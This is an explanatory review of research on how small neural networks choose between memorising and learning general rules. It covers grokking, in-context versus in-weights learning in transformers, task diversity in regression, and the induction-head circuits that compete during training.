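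The two times are equal at about 243,000 weights in this example. The ten primes fall in almost the same order whether ranked by the measured crossing or by the size at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988. However, consistent grokking began at sizes about 32 per cent smaller than predicted, and this gap changed with the training settings. The time to generalise may also include some time spent memorising, because Song and Ye could not measure the two processes separately in the same run.

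A larger prime means a larger table, which takes up more of a network's capacity and takes longer to memorise. The formulas predict that above a prime of about 168, or roughly 14,000 training examples, networks of every size learn the rule first and none consistently groks. Song and Ye's 95 per cent interval for this limit is 149 to 193. In tests with larger primes, they found five cases of consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. In these experiments, more data favoured learning the rule first and more weights favoured memorising first, so the order depended on both the environment and the learner.

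### When more data slow learning down

More data can make a rule more likely to win and still make it slower to learn. So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found this with Needleman–Wunsch tables, which biologists use to align DNA sequences. Each table compares two strings of letters, and each inner cell follows from three neighbours:

M(i, j) = max{M(i−1, j−1) + s, M(i−1, j) − 5, M(i, j−1) − 5}

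where s is 5 if the two letters match and −4 if they differ. The top left cell is 0, and each step along the top or left edge subtracts 5. If both strings begin with A, the first inner cell is the largest of 0 + 5, −5 − 5 and −5 − 5, which is 5.

In experiments by So and colleagues, small transformers had to produce the whole six-by-six table for two five-letter strings, and an answer counted only if every cell was right. The networks trained on between 200 and 100,000 of the roughly one million possible pairs. They reached 98 per cent accuracy on new pairs in the fewest training steps with an intermediate number of examples, and needed more steps with the largest sets. Larger sets did not slow networks learning three-digit multiplication, even at 500,000 examples, but they did slow networks that had to write out the intermediate steps of a multiplication.

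The larger sets needed more updates but fewer passes through the data. Each update used 160 examples, so the maximum of 50,000 updates covered a set of 5,000 examples 1,600 times but a set of 100,000 only 80 times. Song and Ye's formula gives a similar result. For a network of fixed size, going from p = 97 to p = 139 cuts the epochs needed to generalise by about 15 per cent, but each epoch has about twice as many examples, so the network processes about 75 per cent more examples. Neither result means that larger sets lead to a worse final network.

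To find out what the extra updates were for, So and colleagues added four random bits to the end of every correct table. A network can work out the table from the rule, but it can only memorise the suffix. With few examples, networks learned tables and suffixes at about the same rate and failed on new pairs. With more examples, they fitted the long tables before the short suffixes. Early in learning, the share of training tables they got right was roughly the share of suffixes they had memorised plus their accuracy on new pairs. For example, a network that had memorised 20 per cent of the suffixes and got 30 per cent of new tables right would get about half of its training tables right.

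This suggests that the networks were memorising and learning the rule at the same time, and that a partly learned rule helped them fit the training set. Over some range of training set sizes, adding examples let them fit the whole set in fewer updates. But the suffixes took longer to memorise as the set grew, so whatever the rule did not yet explain probably also took longer to fit.

That does not explain why tasks differ. To find out, So and colleagues turned to cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change based on their own values and those of their two neighbours. In every task, the network had to predict the next eight rows of 20 cells, so only the rule differed. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. In Rule 150, it becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1. In Rule 110, it becomes 1 for five of the eight possible patterns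 of the three cells. There is one bit of uncertainty about a new cell, and the table shows how much of it an ideal predictor could remove by looking at a limited number of the three cells.

| Rule | No cells | One cell | Two cells | All three | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.046 | 0.094 | 0.750 | 1 | Faster, then level |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Slower at large sizes |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Rarely generalised in the time allowed |

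Learning only part of Rule 110 helps a network a little. Under Rule 90, looking at one neighbour doesn't help until the network also takes account of the other. This is true across all possible rows, but a small sample will contain accidental patterns. The share of examples in which a cell's new state matches its left neighbour's old state typically differs from half by 2.5 percentage points in a sample of 400, and by 0.25 points in a sample of 40,000. A network may be able to start from such an accidental pattern and build up to the full rule, but the pattern weakens as the sample grows.

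To test this, So and colleagues trained networks on rows with 13 to 15 ones out of 20 and tested them on ordinary random rows. When about 70 per cent of cells are 1, a cell's two neighbours agree about 58 per cent of the time, so guessing 0 under Rule 90 beats chance. When one neighbour is known to be 1, guessing 0 is right about 70 per cent of the time. With large training sets, these networks learned the rule in far fewer updates than networks trained on representative rows.

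To test the effect of accidental patterns directly, So and colleagues built two kinds of training set with 2,000 examples and the same correct outputs. They left accidental links between single cells and the first new row in one kind and balanced the other to remove them. Networks took longer on average to fit the balanced set. This supports the explanation, but balancing also changed other properties of the rows, and the test measured how fast networks fitted the training set rather than how fast they generalised. So and colleagues have not yet measured comparable patterns in the alignment tables, so they cannot say how much of the original slowdown comes from losing them.

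## What makes a transformer read the answer from its prompt rather than store it in its weights?

The networks in the arithmetic experiments had to answer from their weights. A transformer can also use examples in its prompt, the input it receives along with a question. In-context learning (ICL) means working out the answer from those examples without changing the weights. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations the network stored in its weights during training. When both would give the right answer, the training data strongly affect which one a transformer uses.

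### Two ways to name a character

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) designed a task that a transformer can solve with either strategy. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence had eight drawings, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth drawing, the query, whose label the transformer had to predict. If the query's character was also among the eight, the transformer could copy the label next to it. Because every character kept the same label throughout training, the transformer could also recall the label from its weights.

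Separate tests measure the two strategies. In the ICL test, the prompt contains four drawings each of two characters that were not in the training data, with one character labelled 0 and the other 1 at random. Labels stored in the weights don't help, so a model that ignores the prompt gets half the answers right. In the IWL test, the characters keep their training labels, but the query's character does not appear in the prompt. A random guess is right about once in 1,600 tries.

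In-context learning (ICL) on this task resembles a generalising solution, since copying the label from the prompt works for any character, including new ones. In-weights learning (IWL) resembles a lookup table. A table of labels takes about 17,000 bits for 1,600 characters and about 175,000 bits for 12,800, while the copying procedure stays the same length.

The contrast between ICL and IWL differs from the one between generalising and memorising. A network that has learned to add modulo 113 answers from its weights, yet it has found a rule. Even on Omniglot, IWL requires some generalising, because one stored label has to cover the handwriting of 20 people. A network using ICL on this task looks up the label in the prompt without learning which label belongs to which character, so it answers wrongly if the prompt is wrong.

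### Clusters, rare characters and changing labels

Chan and colleagues called a sequence bursty if the query's character appeared three times in the prompt. Another character also appeared three times, so the transformer could not succeed by giving the most common label. In the remaining sequences, they drew the characters at random. With 1,600 characters to draw from, the query's character would be among the eight in the prompt in only about one in 200 of these sequences, so the transformer could almost never copy the label from the prompt. They found that a larger share of bursty sequences led to more in-context learning (ICL) and less in-weights learning (IWL). Ordinary text is bursty too, since a name that is rare in the language may recur several times on one page.

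They then kept 90 per cent of the sequences bursty and made the labels harder to store. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings, strengthened ICL and weakened IWL. ICL also became stronger when each character had several possible labels but kept the same one throughout a sequence. Models trained on all 20 drawings of each character used ICL more than models trained on only one. Varied drawings also make copying harder, because the transformer has to match one person's handwriting with another's, but they hindered IWL more.

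In all these experiments, whatever increased in-context learning (ICL) reduced in-weights learning (IWL). A single model did well at both only when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the r-th most common character proportional to 1/r^z, so frequency falls more steeply when z is larger. At z = 0, all 12,800 characters were equally common, and the model used only ICL. At z = 1, the ten most common characters made up about 29 per cent of all appearances, and most of the others made up less than 0.01 per cent each. The model stored the labels of those ten in its weights and still used ICL for new characters, but it never learned the labels of the rare ones.

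The rare cases in Feldman's theory were worth memorising because nothing else predicted their labels. Here the prompt usually supplies the label, so a long tail of rare characters makes a model more likely to learn to read the label there. When the Zipf exponent z is 2, the ten most common characters make up 94 per cent of appearances, and a later study found that in-context learning never emerged. Word frequencies in natural languages have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues caution that the best exponent may differ in other training set-ups.

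The data were not enough on their own. Chan and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one item at a time and carries a running summary forward, on the same sequences. These networks had as many layers and weights as the transformer, but they never beat chance on the ICL test under any settings the researchers tried. They were also worse than the transformer at IWL, so their failure at ICL was not the result of storing labels in their weights more effectively.

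### Why in-context learning fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps. All their sequences were bursty, so the model could always solve the task by copying. But accuracy on the ICL test peaked and then declined, while accuracy on the IWL test slowly increased. This decline in ICL is called transience. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the decline.

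The data affected how fast in-context learning (ICL) faded. ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly when the data had more characters. Singh and colleagues also compared two sets of 256,000 drawings, one with 12,800 characters drawn 20 times each and the other with 1,600 characters drawn 160 times each. ICL was stronger and lasted longer in the set with more characters. When character frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1, ICL peaked and declined later.

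Wider transformers also kept ICL for longer. To find out why, Singh and colleagues trained models on data that only one of the strategies could solve. Extra width consistently improved IWL but not ICL. They concluded that width probably helps preserve ICL by reducing competition for space in the network. If so, this is an example of claim A, that storing examples takes room from a more general method.

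Singh and colleagues found that weight decay slowed the fading of ICL. At suitable strengths, ICL did not fade during their training runs, and IWL declined slightly instead. This suggests that copying from the prompt needs smaller weights than storing the labels, just as the rule for addition needs smaller weights than the table. In grokking, weight decay moves a network from stored answers to a general method. Here the network found the general method first, and weight decay kept it from switching to stored answers. Weight decay worked when they applied it to the image encoder or to the layers where earlier research had located stored facts, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers, which move information between positions in the prompt.

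It is still unclear why training without a penalty favours stored labels over copying, when copying already gives the right answer. Singh and colleagues suggest that the reason is imprecise matching, though they had not tested this. Attention divides a total weight of 1 among the items in the prompt, and no item's share is ever exactly zero, so the wrong labels always have a little influence. If a model gives the right label a probability of 0.99, its loss is about 0.01, and training will continue to favour any strategy that can reduce it further.

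### Rival strategies with shared parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied what replaces ICL. They trained a two-layer transformer on 12,800 characters, with two labelled drawings and a query in each prompt. At the end of training, the network did barely better than chance if the correct label was missing from the prompt. But if the label was there, even beside the wrong drawing, the network chose it over the other label 98.7 per cent of the time. It had stored which label belonged to each character but used this knowledge only to choose between the labels in the prompt. The researchers call this hybrid "context-constrained in-weights learning".

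The hybrid uses much of the same mechanism as ICL. In both, the second layer finds a label in the prompt and copies it to the output, but the first layer changes. During the ICL phase, the first layer adds information about each drawing to the label that follows, so the second layer can find the label next to the matching drawing. Later the first layer stops doing this, and the second layer picks out the label that went with the character in training. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into copies of the network from earlier in training, those copies behaved almost as before, except for those from the very beginning of training.

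In-context learning (ICL) can depend on the strategy that later replaces it. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on sequences that reassigned the labels every time, so that only ICL could work. The network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of the finished network and kept that layer fixed.

This layer had also been used for ICL earlier in its own training, which might explain why it helped. The researchers therefore trained another network on data that only the hybrid could solve, and borrowed its second layer at various points in training. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences still made ICL learnable, but earlier and later ones did not. So during part of training, learning to store labels also builds part of what a network needs to read them from the prompt.

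Singh and colleagues captured this mixture of help and competition in a small mathematical model. Training adjusts four vectors (lists of numbers) to minimise

(‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) × ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + k‖ad‖²

Starred letters are the target values, and each product multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the others. The bracket is the ICL error, and the factor after it is the hybrid's error. Both strategies use b and c, which represent the shared second layer. The last term penalises having both a and d, because the first layer cannot fully support both strategies.

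In the simulation, a had 20 entries and d had 160, so a was quicker to learn and in-context learning (ICL) appeared first. But when μ is above zero, even perfect ICL leaves some loss, which disappears only when d reaches its target and a shrinks to zero, so ICL fades. If μ is zero, both strategies can reach zero loss, and the one learned faster stays.

This suggested that ICL would last if copying were as accurate as using stored labels. To make matching easier, the researchers replaced the matching drawing in each prompt with an exact copy of the query. The training set still included 20 drawings of each character. ICL then persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer, but ICL fades so slowly at that size that this result is less conclusive.

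### Stable tasks and reliable cues

Both fading studies kept each character's label fixed and always printed it correctly in the prompt. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, varied these two properties separately. The first, environmental stability, is how much the task stays the same from one training step to the next. The second, cue reliability, is how well a single prompt specifies the current task. Evolutionary biologists use the same two properties to predict when organisms adjust to their surroundings within a lifetime instead of inheriting a fixed trait.

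In one of their tasks, the transformer saw ten points on a wave, y = A sin(x + φ), and had to predict the height at another value of x. The height A and the shift φ changed at each training step t:

(A, φ)ₜ = α(A, φ)ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)(A, φ)_new

The new values were random, between 0.5 and 1.5 for A and between 0 and 2π for φ. Stability is measured by α, which ranges from 0, where every step has an unrelated wave, to 1, where the wave never changes. To make the cues less reliable, the researchers added random noise with variance σ² to the heights in the prompt.

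The other task used Omniglot, with a hidden label of 0 or 1 for each of the 1,623 characters. At each step, a label stayed the same with probability γ and otherwise flipped. Stability, again written α, is now 2γ − 1, so it is 0 when a label has an even chance of flipping. The prompt contained two labelled drawings, one of which showed the same character as the query. Each prompt label was correct with probability ρ, which measures cue reliability. At ρ = 0.5, the prompt labels carry no information.

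To see which strategy a network used, Ku and colleagues gave it prompts from a new task, unrelated to the one it was training on. They compared its answers with the answer that the prompt implied and with the one that was right for the current training task. If E_ICL and E_IWL are the errors measured against these two answers, the ICL preference score is

S = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL)

A network with an error of 0.1 against the prompt's answer and 0.9 against the training task's answer scores 0.9, so it relies mostly on the prompt. The score measures the balance between reading the prompt and using stored answers, so a network with equal errors scores 0.5, however large those errors are.

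The researchers combined 11 levels of stability with 12 levels of cue reliability on each task. Nine more settings, for a test on the number of characters, brought the total to 273. They ran each setting from three random starts, for 819 runs in all. Every run trained a four-layer transformer for 50,000 steps.

On both tasks, networks relied on their weights when the task was stable and on the prompt when the task changed often and the cues were reliable. One bold heading in the paper mistakenly reads "Stable environments favor ICL". The text below it reports the opposite, and the heading on Ku and colleagues' conference slides is "Stable environments favor IWL". Within each task, the architecture and optimiser were the same at every setting, so these results are further evidence against claim C, that a learner's preference is the same whatever the data.

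On Omniglot, stability made little difference until it was very high. Below α = 0.95, cue reliability mainly determined the strategy. A rough calculation helps explain why. Each step used 128 sequences, so if all characters are equally common, a given character is the query about once every 13 steps. The table shows how often an ideal learner would be right if it answered with the label that was correct the last time each character was the query.

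| Stability α | Average steps before a label flips | Remembered label still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 200 | 94% |
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 99% |

Copying from the prompt is right with probability ρ. If ρ is 0.9, copying beats remembering at a stability of 0.95 but not at 0.99. A real network usually needs to see a label several times to store it, so stability should have to be even higher before remembering beats copying.

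In the wave task, a higher α also makes the waves less varied, because the equation for A and φ mixes each new wave with the previous one, which pulls both values towards their averages. At α = 0.8 they spread only a third as widely as at α = 0, and one fixed average wave would account for about two-thirds of the variation in the answers. The advantage of IWL at high α therefore comes partly from the waves being less varied, as well as from their changing more slowly. Omniglot does not have this problem, because the two labels remain about equally common however often they flip.

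In one clear exception, networks kept using ICL even if no label ever changed, as long as the labels in the Omniglot prompts were always correct. In biology, an organism in a stable environment tends to lose a flexible trait because maintaining it uses resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that a transformer may need almost no resources to maintain ICL, or that memorising 1,623 labels may be too hard to learn when copying already works perfectly.

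The exception might not last with more training. In Singh and colleagues' first study, which also used fixed labels and correct prompts, ICL eventually faded. Its longest runs had a thousand times as many steps, but they used a deeper, narrower transformer and far more possible labels.

### Why the order reversed

Networks also changed strategy during training, and the direction depended on the task. On Omniglot with fixed labels, they began by reading the answer from the prompt and gradually shifted to storing it in their weights, unless the prompt labels were always correct. On the wave task at α = 0.8, they relied on their weights first and on the prompt later, with the later shift especially clear when the points had little noise.

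Ku and colleagues argue that a network first adopts whichever strategy is easier to learn. On Omniglot, reading the answer from the prompt is easier, because the network only has to compare the query with two drawings and copy a label. To store the answers in its weights, it would have to memorise 1,623 separate labels. For waves, storing is easier. The network can quickly memorise one wave, but to use the prompt it has to learn how to fit a curve to ten points.

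They measured the difficulty of learning by adding up the loss over the whole of training. The measure comes from the same theory of description length that compares tables with rules:

L(D) = −Σ log P(yₜ | xₜ, θₜ₋₁)

Here θₜ₋₁ is the network's state after training on the first t − 1 examples, so the network predicts each answer before learning from it. With logarithms to base 2, the total is the number of bits needed to send all the answers to someone who has the questions and trains an identical network along the way. Suppose a network guesses yes-or-no labels for 1,000 examples and then gets everything right with full confidence. Its total is 1,000 bits, or 10,000 bits if it takes 10,000 examples to reach that point.

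Ku and colleagues measured each strategy separately, in environments where the other was of little use. For ICL, the task changed completely at every step and the cues were perfect. For IWL, the task never changed and the cues were useless or very noisy. The total loss was much lower for ICL on Omniglot and much lower for IWL on the wave task. In both cases, networks had first adopted the strategy with the lower total loss.

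This measure does not isolate the speed of learning, because a strategy that is quick to learn but always leaves a small error keeps adding to its total for all 50,000 steps. For waves, the researchers also summed squared errors, which rise and fall with the code length but are not in bits.

Ku and colleagues tested this more directly by making the labels easier to memorise and seeing whether the order of the strategies changed. They reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to as few as 100, with nearly fixed labels (α = 0.999) and prompt labels that were right 95 per cent of the time. Seeing every character at least once takes about 13,000 random queries with 1,623 characters but only about 520 with 100. With all 1,623, networks relied on ICL from early in training onwards. With 100, they began with IWL, scoring below 0.2 for ICL preference, and later switched to ICL. This is good evidence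 that how hard each strategy is to learn determines which comes first.

The later switch is harder to explain. By the calculation behind the table, an ideal learner that remembered the latest labels would be right more than 99 per cent of the time here, compared with 95 per cent for copying, so the network should have settled on IWL. One possible reason it didn't is that the researchers gradually reduced the size of the weight updates during training. Each label flips about 25 times in 50,000 steps, and a network may be unable to keep its stored labels up to date when each update is tiny.

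Ku and colleagues conclude that the environment determines which strategy works better in the end, while how hard each strategy is to learn determines which appears first. Their results mostly support this, as long as "works better" takes account of how fast the network can update what it has stored. The difficulty of learning a strategy depends partly on how well the task suits the architecture, not just on the environment. The evidence comes from small networks on two artificial tasks, with runs of about half an hour each, so it does not show whether or how soon a large language model would change strategy.

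### Changing the network or the prompts

The design of the network can affect whether a transformer reads the answer from its prompt or stores it in its weights. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained several transformers on Omniglot with fixed labels and only bursty sequences. One was an ordinary 12-layer transformer. Another had four layers and passed its input through them three times. A third started with four layers and grew to 12 by duplicating some of them at 50,000 and 100,000 training steps. The looped and grown transformers both kept more ICL and developed less IWL than the ordinary one.

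The task was the same for all of them, so only differences between the learners could have shifted the balance. However, an ordinary four-layer transformer was about as accurate as the grown one on both tests. The grown network may therefore have kept its in-context learning because it started out shallow rather than because it reused layers.

The effect of depth itself is unsettled. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues found that 12-layer transformers used ICL more than four-layer ones under the same conditions, while Singh and colleagues had found no consistent effect in 2023. Chen and colleagues got a clearer result by changing the part of the network that turns each drawing into a list of numbers. When they lengthened this list from 64 numbers to 512, ICL almost disappeared and IWL improved greatly,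 even though they compressed the list back to 64 numbers before passing it to the transformer. They suggest that a richer description of the query lets the transformer answer without using the prompt.

Chen and colleagues also examined how transformers represented the query internally. In models that were good at in-weights learning (IWL), representations of drawings of the same character clustered together. In models that were good at in-context learning (ICL), the representations separated according to the label in the prompt. Few models did both well, and the researchers suspected that the two kinds of information interfere when they share one representation space. They built a network that encodes the prompt and the query separately and combines them only at the end. It did well on both tests under a range of conditions in which ordinary transformers did well on only one. The conflict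 between ICL and IWL therefore came partly from the architecture in these experiments, which so far cover only small artificial tasks with a single value as the answer.

The choice of training prompts also matters for models that already have both abilities. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) gave four open language models further training on tasks such as translation and writing database queries, with up to five solved examples in each prompt. When they chose these examples at random, the models steadily lost the ability to use them. By the end of training, the models gained little even from prompts that contained a close match to the question, and on such prompts they did worse than models trained without examples.

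Models trained with only the most similar examples learned less in their weights and usually did worse when no similar example was available. They were also more likely to copy an answer without matching its question to the one asked. Malu and colleagues tested this with prompts that included a paraphrase of the question but attached each answer to the wrong example. A model that matches questions would give the answer next to the paraphrase, but models trained only on similar examples were more likely to copy one of the others.

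A mixture of training prompts worked best. Some had only random examples, some had only similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones, so the model had to learn which example was relevant. Some prompts also included paraphrases of the question. Models trained this way kept both in-context and in-weights learning and were accurate whether or not the prompt contained a close match. Removing the paraphrases lowered accuracy on questions with a very similar example in the prompt, and removing the similar examples lowered it on questions with a moderately similar one.

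## How many different tasks must a model see before it learns the method they share?

On Omniglot, a transformer that uses its prompt only has to find the matching drawing and copy its label. Other prompts require more work. If a prompt lists points near a line, for example, the model has to estimate the slope before it can predict the next point. A model trained on only a few lines could store them and choose the one that fits best, while a model trained on a great many might instead learn how to fit a line. Task diversity, the number of distinct tasks in the training mixture, partly determines which approach a transformer learns.

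### Two ways to fit a line

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression with eight input variables. Each task is a list w of eight weights, and the answer y in each example is the weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance s² = 0.25. Each prompt gives up to 16 examples from one task, and the transformer predicts each answer from the examples before it.

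Before training, the researchers drew a pool of M tasks from a normal distribution. Every training prompt used a task from the pool, with new inputs and new noise. They then tested the transformers on tasks from the pool and on new tasks from the same distribution.

If only the M tasks in the pool existed, the best estimate of w would be a weighted average of them:

w_mem = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M

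Each pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2s²), where Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples so far, and the pᵢ add up to 1. If any task from the normal distribution could come up, the best estimate would be ridge regression, with its penalty on large weights set by the noise:

w_ridge = (XᵀX + s²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X contains the inputs so far, y the answers, and I is the identity matrix.

To see how the two predictors differ, suppose there is one input variable, the pool contains only the slopes −1 and 1, and every example in the prompt has x = 1 and happens to have no noise.

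| True slope | Examples | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in the pool) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 (in the pool) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 (new) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 (new) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The memorising predictor is almost exactly right after one example if the slope is in the pool, but if the slope is new, more examples only bring it closer to a wrong answer. Ridge regression needs more examples but approaches the right answer in both cases.

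Raventós and colleagues trained their main transformer on 128 million prompts, however many tasks were in the pool. With up to about 64 tasks, it matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, while the memorising predictor still did much worse.

To locate the threshold, the researchers trained the transformer on more prompts without adding tasks. With pools of about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, the extra prompts moved it away from ridge regression, as one might expect if more practice on each task encourages memorising. With 32,768 tasks or more, they moved it closer. The researchers therefore put the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks.

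Above the threshold, the transformer did not reach the lowest possible training loss. For any finite pool of training tasks, the memorising predictor has the lowest expected loss on those tasks, so a learner that always minimised this loss would never end up with ridge regression. Something in the architecture or the training procedure must have kept the transformer from memorising.

To test whether the transformer had merely stored the pool imprecisely, the researchers replaced each task in the memorising predictor with a cloud of similar tasks, choosing the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor.

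### What moves the threshold

The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 input variables, 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. It grew about in proportion to the number of variables, although the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially. With stronger weight decay, the transformer generalised from fewer tasks but made worse predictions.

A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, an eighth of the main transformer's. By the usual count for this design, it also has an eighth of the weights, about 200,000 instead of 1.6 million. This would fit a storage limit, where the model switches from memorising to the general method once there are too many tasks per weight. However, widening the main transformer did not raise its threshold, and Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity affects the threshold only up to a certain model size.

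They also checked whether the smaller transformer generalised only because training ended too soon. Below the threshold, it approached ridge regression early in training and then turned back towards the memorising predictor. Each fourfold increase in the number of tasks delayed this turn by a factor of about 1.9. Above the threshold, it kept approaching ridge regression, and training four times as long did not move the threshold. The researchers caution that even these runs were finite and used a decaying learning rate.

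### Learning to learn from scrambled pictures

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found a similar change with pictures. They turned the MNIST digits into thousands of tasks by multiplying the pixels by a random matrix and shuffling the ten labels, differently for each task. Each prompt contained a series of labelled pictures from one task, and the transformer had to label the next picture.

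When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorised them. It labelled even the first picture in a prompt well, and seeing more examples did not help. With more tasks, its accuracy improved during a prompt, but only on tasks from training, so it was using the examples to identify a task it had stored. With many tasks, its accuracy also improved on tasks it had not seen in training. After training on scrambled digits, it classified scrambled pictures of clothing with 62 per cent accuracy after seeing 99 examples. An ordinary network that updated its weights after each example reached 51 per cent.

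This general ability appeared only when a large enough model was trained on at least 8,192 (2¹³) tasks. A larger model therefore made generalising possible here, whereas in regression it raised the number of tasks needed. The two results are compatible if a model needs a certain size to carry out the general method and can use any further capacity to memorise. Across several architectures, performance depended more on how much information a model could carry forward from earlier in the prompt than on its number of weights.

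The outcome after 50,000 training steps depended on the batch size as well as the number of tasks. Runs ended in memorising, in general learning or on a plateau where the loss had barely fallen. More tasks made the plateau longer, and larger batches made it shorter.

During the plateau, the transformer memorised small biases in the training data and got slightly worse on new tasks. Kirsch and colleagues then made part of each batch easier to memorise by keeping its labels in a fixed order. The plateau disappeared, and the transformer still learned the general method. They suspect that memorising a little first helps a transformer find that method.

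### Four ways to predict a random sequence

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced how a transformer carries out the two kinds of strategy, which neither of the other studies did. They used Markov chains, which are random sequences where the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, so a table of 100 probabilities describes it completely. They drew K tables at random and trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 256 states, with each sequence generated by one of the K chains.

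Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, had already mapped the strategies that transformers use in this setting. Two of them work for any chain, because they only count what has happened so far in the sequence. One counts single states and the other counts pairs:

P(next state is t) = (n_t + 1)/(n + 10)

P(next state is t, given that the current state is m) = (n_mt + 1)/(n_m + 10)

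Here n is the length of the sequence so far, n_t is how often state t has appeared, n_m is how often the current state m appeared before now, and n_mt is how often t came straight after m. Suppose state 7 makes up 30 of the first 250 states. The current state, 3, has appeared 25 times before, and 7 followed it 12 of those times. Counting single states gives 7 a probability of 31/260, or 0.12. Counting pairs gives 13/35, or 0.37.

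In the other two strategies, the model memorises the K tables. It infers which chain probably produced the sequence, then uses the stored probabilities for that chain. One strategy identifies the chain from how often each state appears, and the other from how often each pair of states appears.

Identifying a stored chain takes less evidence than estimating a new one. Choosing among 128 equally likely chains takes seven bits, while counting pairs means estimating 90 probabilities (nine for each of the ten states, since the tenth follows from the rest). In Gibson and colleagues' calculations for 128 chains, the ideal memorising predictor that uses pairs gets close to its best performance after about 100 states, while counting pairs needs about 10,000 to perform comparably. Memorising therefore gives the lower training loss on sequences of 256 states, if the network is able to memorise the chains.

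All the transformers began by counting single states. Those trained on few chains then moved to memorising, identifying chains first from single states and gradually from pairs of states. Those trained on many chains switched abruptly to counting pairs. Those trained on an intermediate number also switched to counting pairs, but later shifted gradually towards memorising, much as in-context learning fades on Omniglot.

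### The circuits that count and recognise

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit for each strategy by replacing each connection's signal, one at a time, with its average over many sequences and measuring how much the predictions changed.

The circuit that counts pairs is an induction head, which researchers had earlier found in large language models. It works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, attention copies each state into the position after it, so every position holds both its own state and the one before.
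2. In the second layer, attention looks for positions where the previous state matches the current one, and averages the states it finds there.

For example, in the sequence 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 2, 3, 5, 3, the current state is 3. The earlier 3s were followed by 7, 7 and 5, so the circuit gives 7 a probability of about two-thirds and 5 about one-third.

The circuit that recognises stored chains encodes every pair of neighbouring states as a list of numbers, averages these lists, and decodes the average together with the current state:

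v = average of λ(previous state, state) over the sequence

prediction = ψ(current state, v)

The first layer computes λ, the second layer's attention takes the average, and the rest of the second layer computes ψ. λ has to encode each pair of states as a unit. If it added a number for one state to a number for the other, the average would depend only on how often each state appeared. It could not distinguish a long sequence that repeats A, B, A, B from one that repeats A, A, B, B, because both are half A and half B.

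To check this account, the researchers took the average v from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted the next state using the first chain's table. They also trained simple decoders to read v, and the results suggest that it mainly records which stored chain is likely, rather than the pair frequencies.

### A race between circuits

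Transformers began to form the induction head when trained on about 94 chains. Near this threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Of 64 transformers trained on 94 chains from different random starts, some formed the induction head early and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps, with few cases in between.

Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between circuits, using a simplified output that mixes two of them:

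P = θP_a + (1 − θ)P_b

P_a and P_b are the probabilities that circuits a and b assign to the correct next state, and θ is the share of the output that comes from circuit a. The model's probability for the correct next state is therefore P = θP_a + (1 − θ)P_b. Training reduces −log P, which changes θ in proportion to (P_a − P_b)/P, so θ rises when P_a is larger than P_b, for example when P_a is 0.3 and P_b is 0.2. The training signal for circuit a is proportional to θ, and the signal for circuit b is proportional to 1 − θ. The two signals are equally strong at the start, when θ = 0.5, but by the time θ reaches 0.95, circuit b's signal is a nineteenth as strong as circuit a's.

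The model can therefore settle on the circuit that predicts better early in training, even if circuit b would have made better predictions with enough training. This requires θ to change faster than the circuits themselves. The equation only illustrates the competition, since a transformer has no single parameter that corresponds to θ.

More chains take longer to memorise, but the induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are. So with fewer than about 94 chains, memorising is faster and the induction head never forms.

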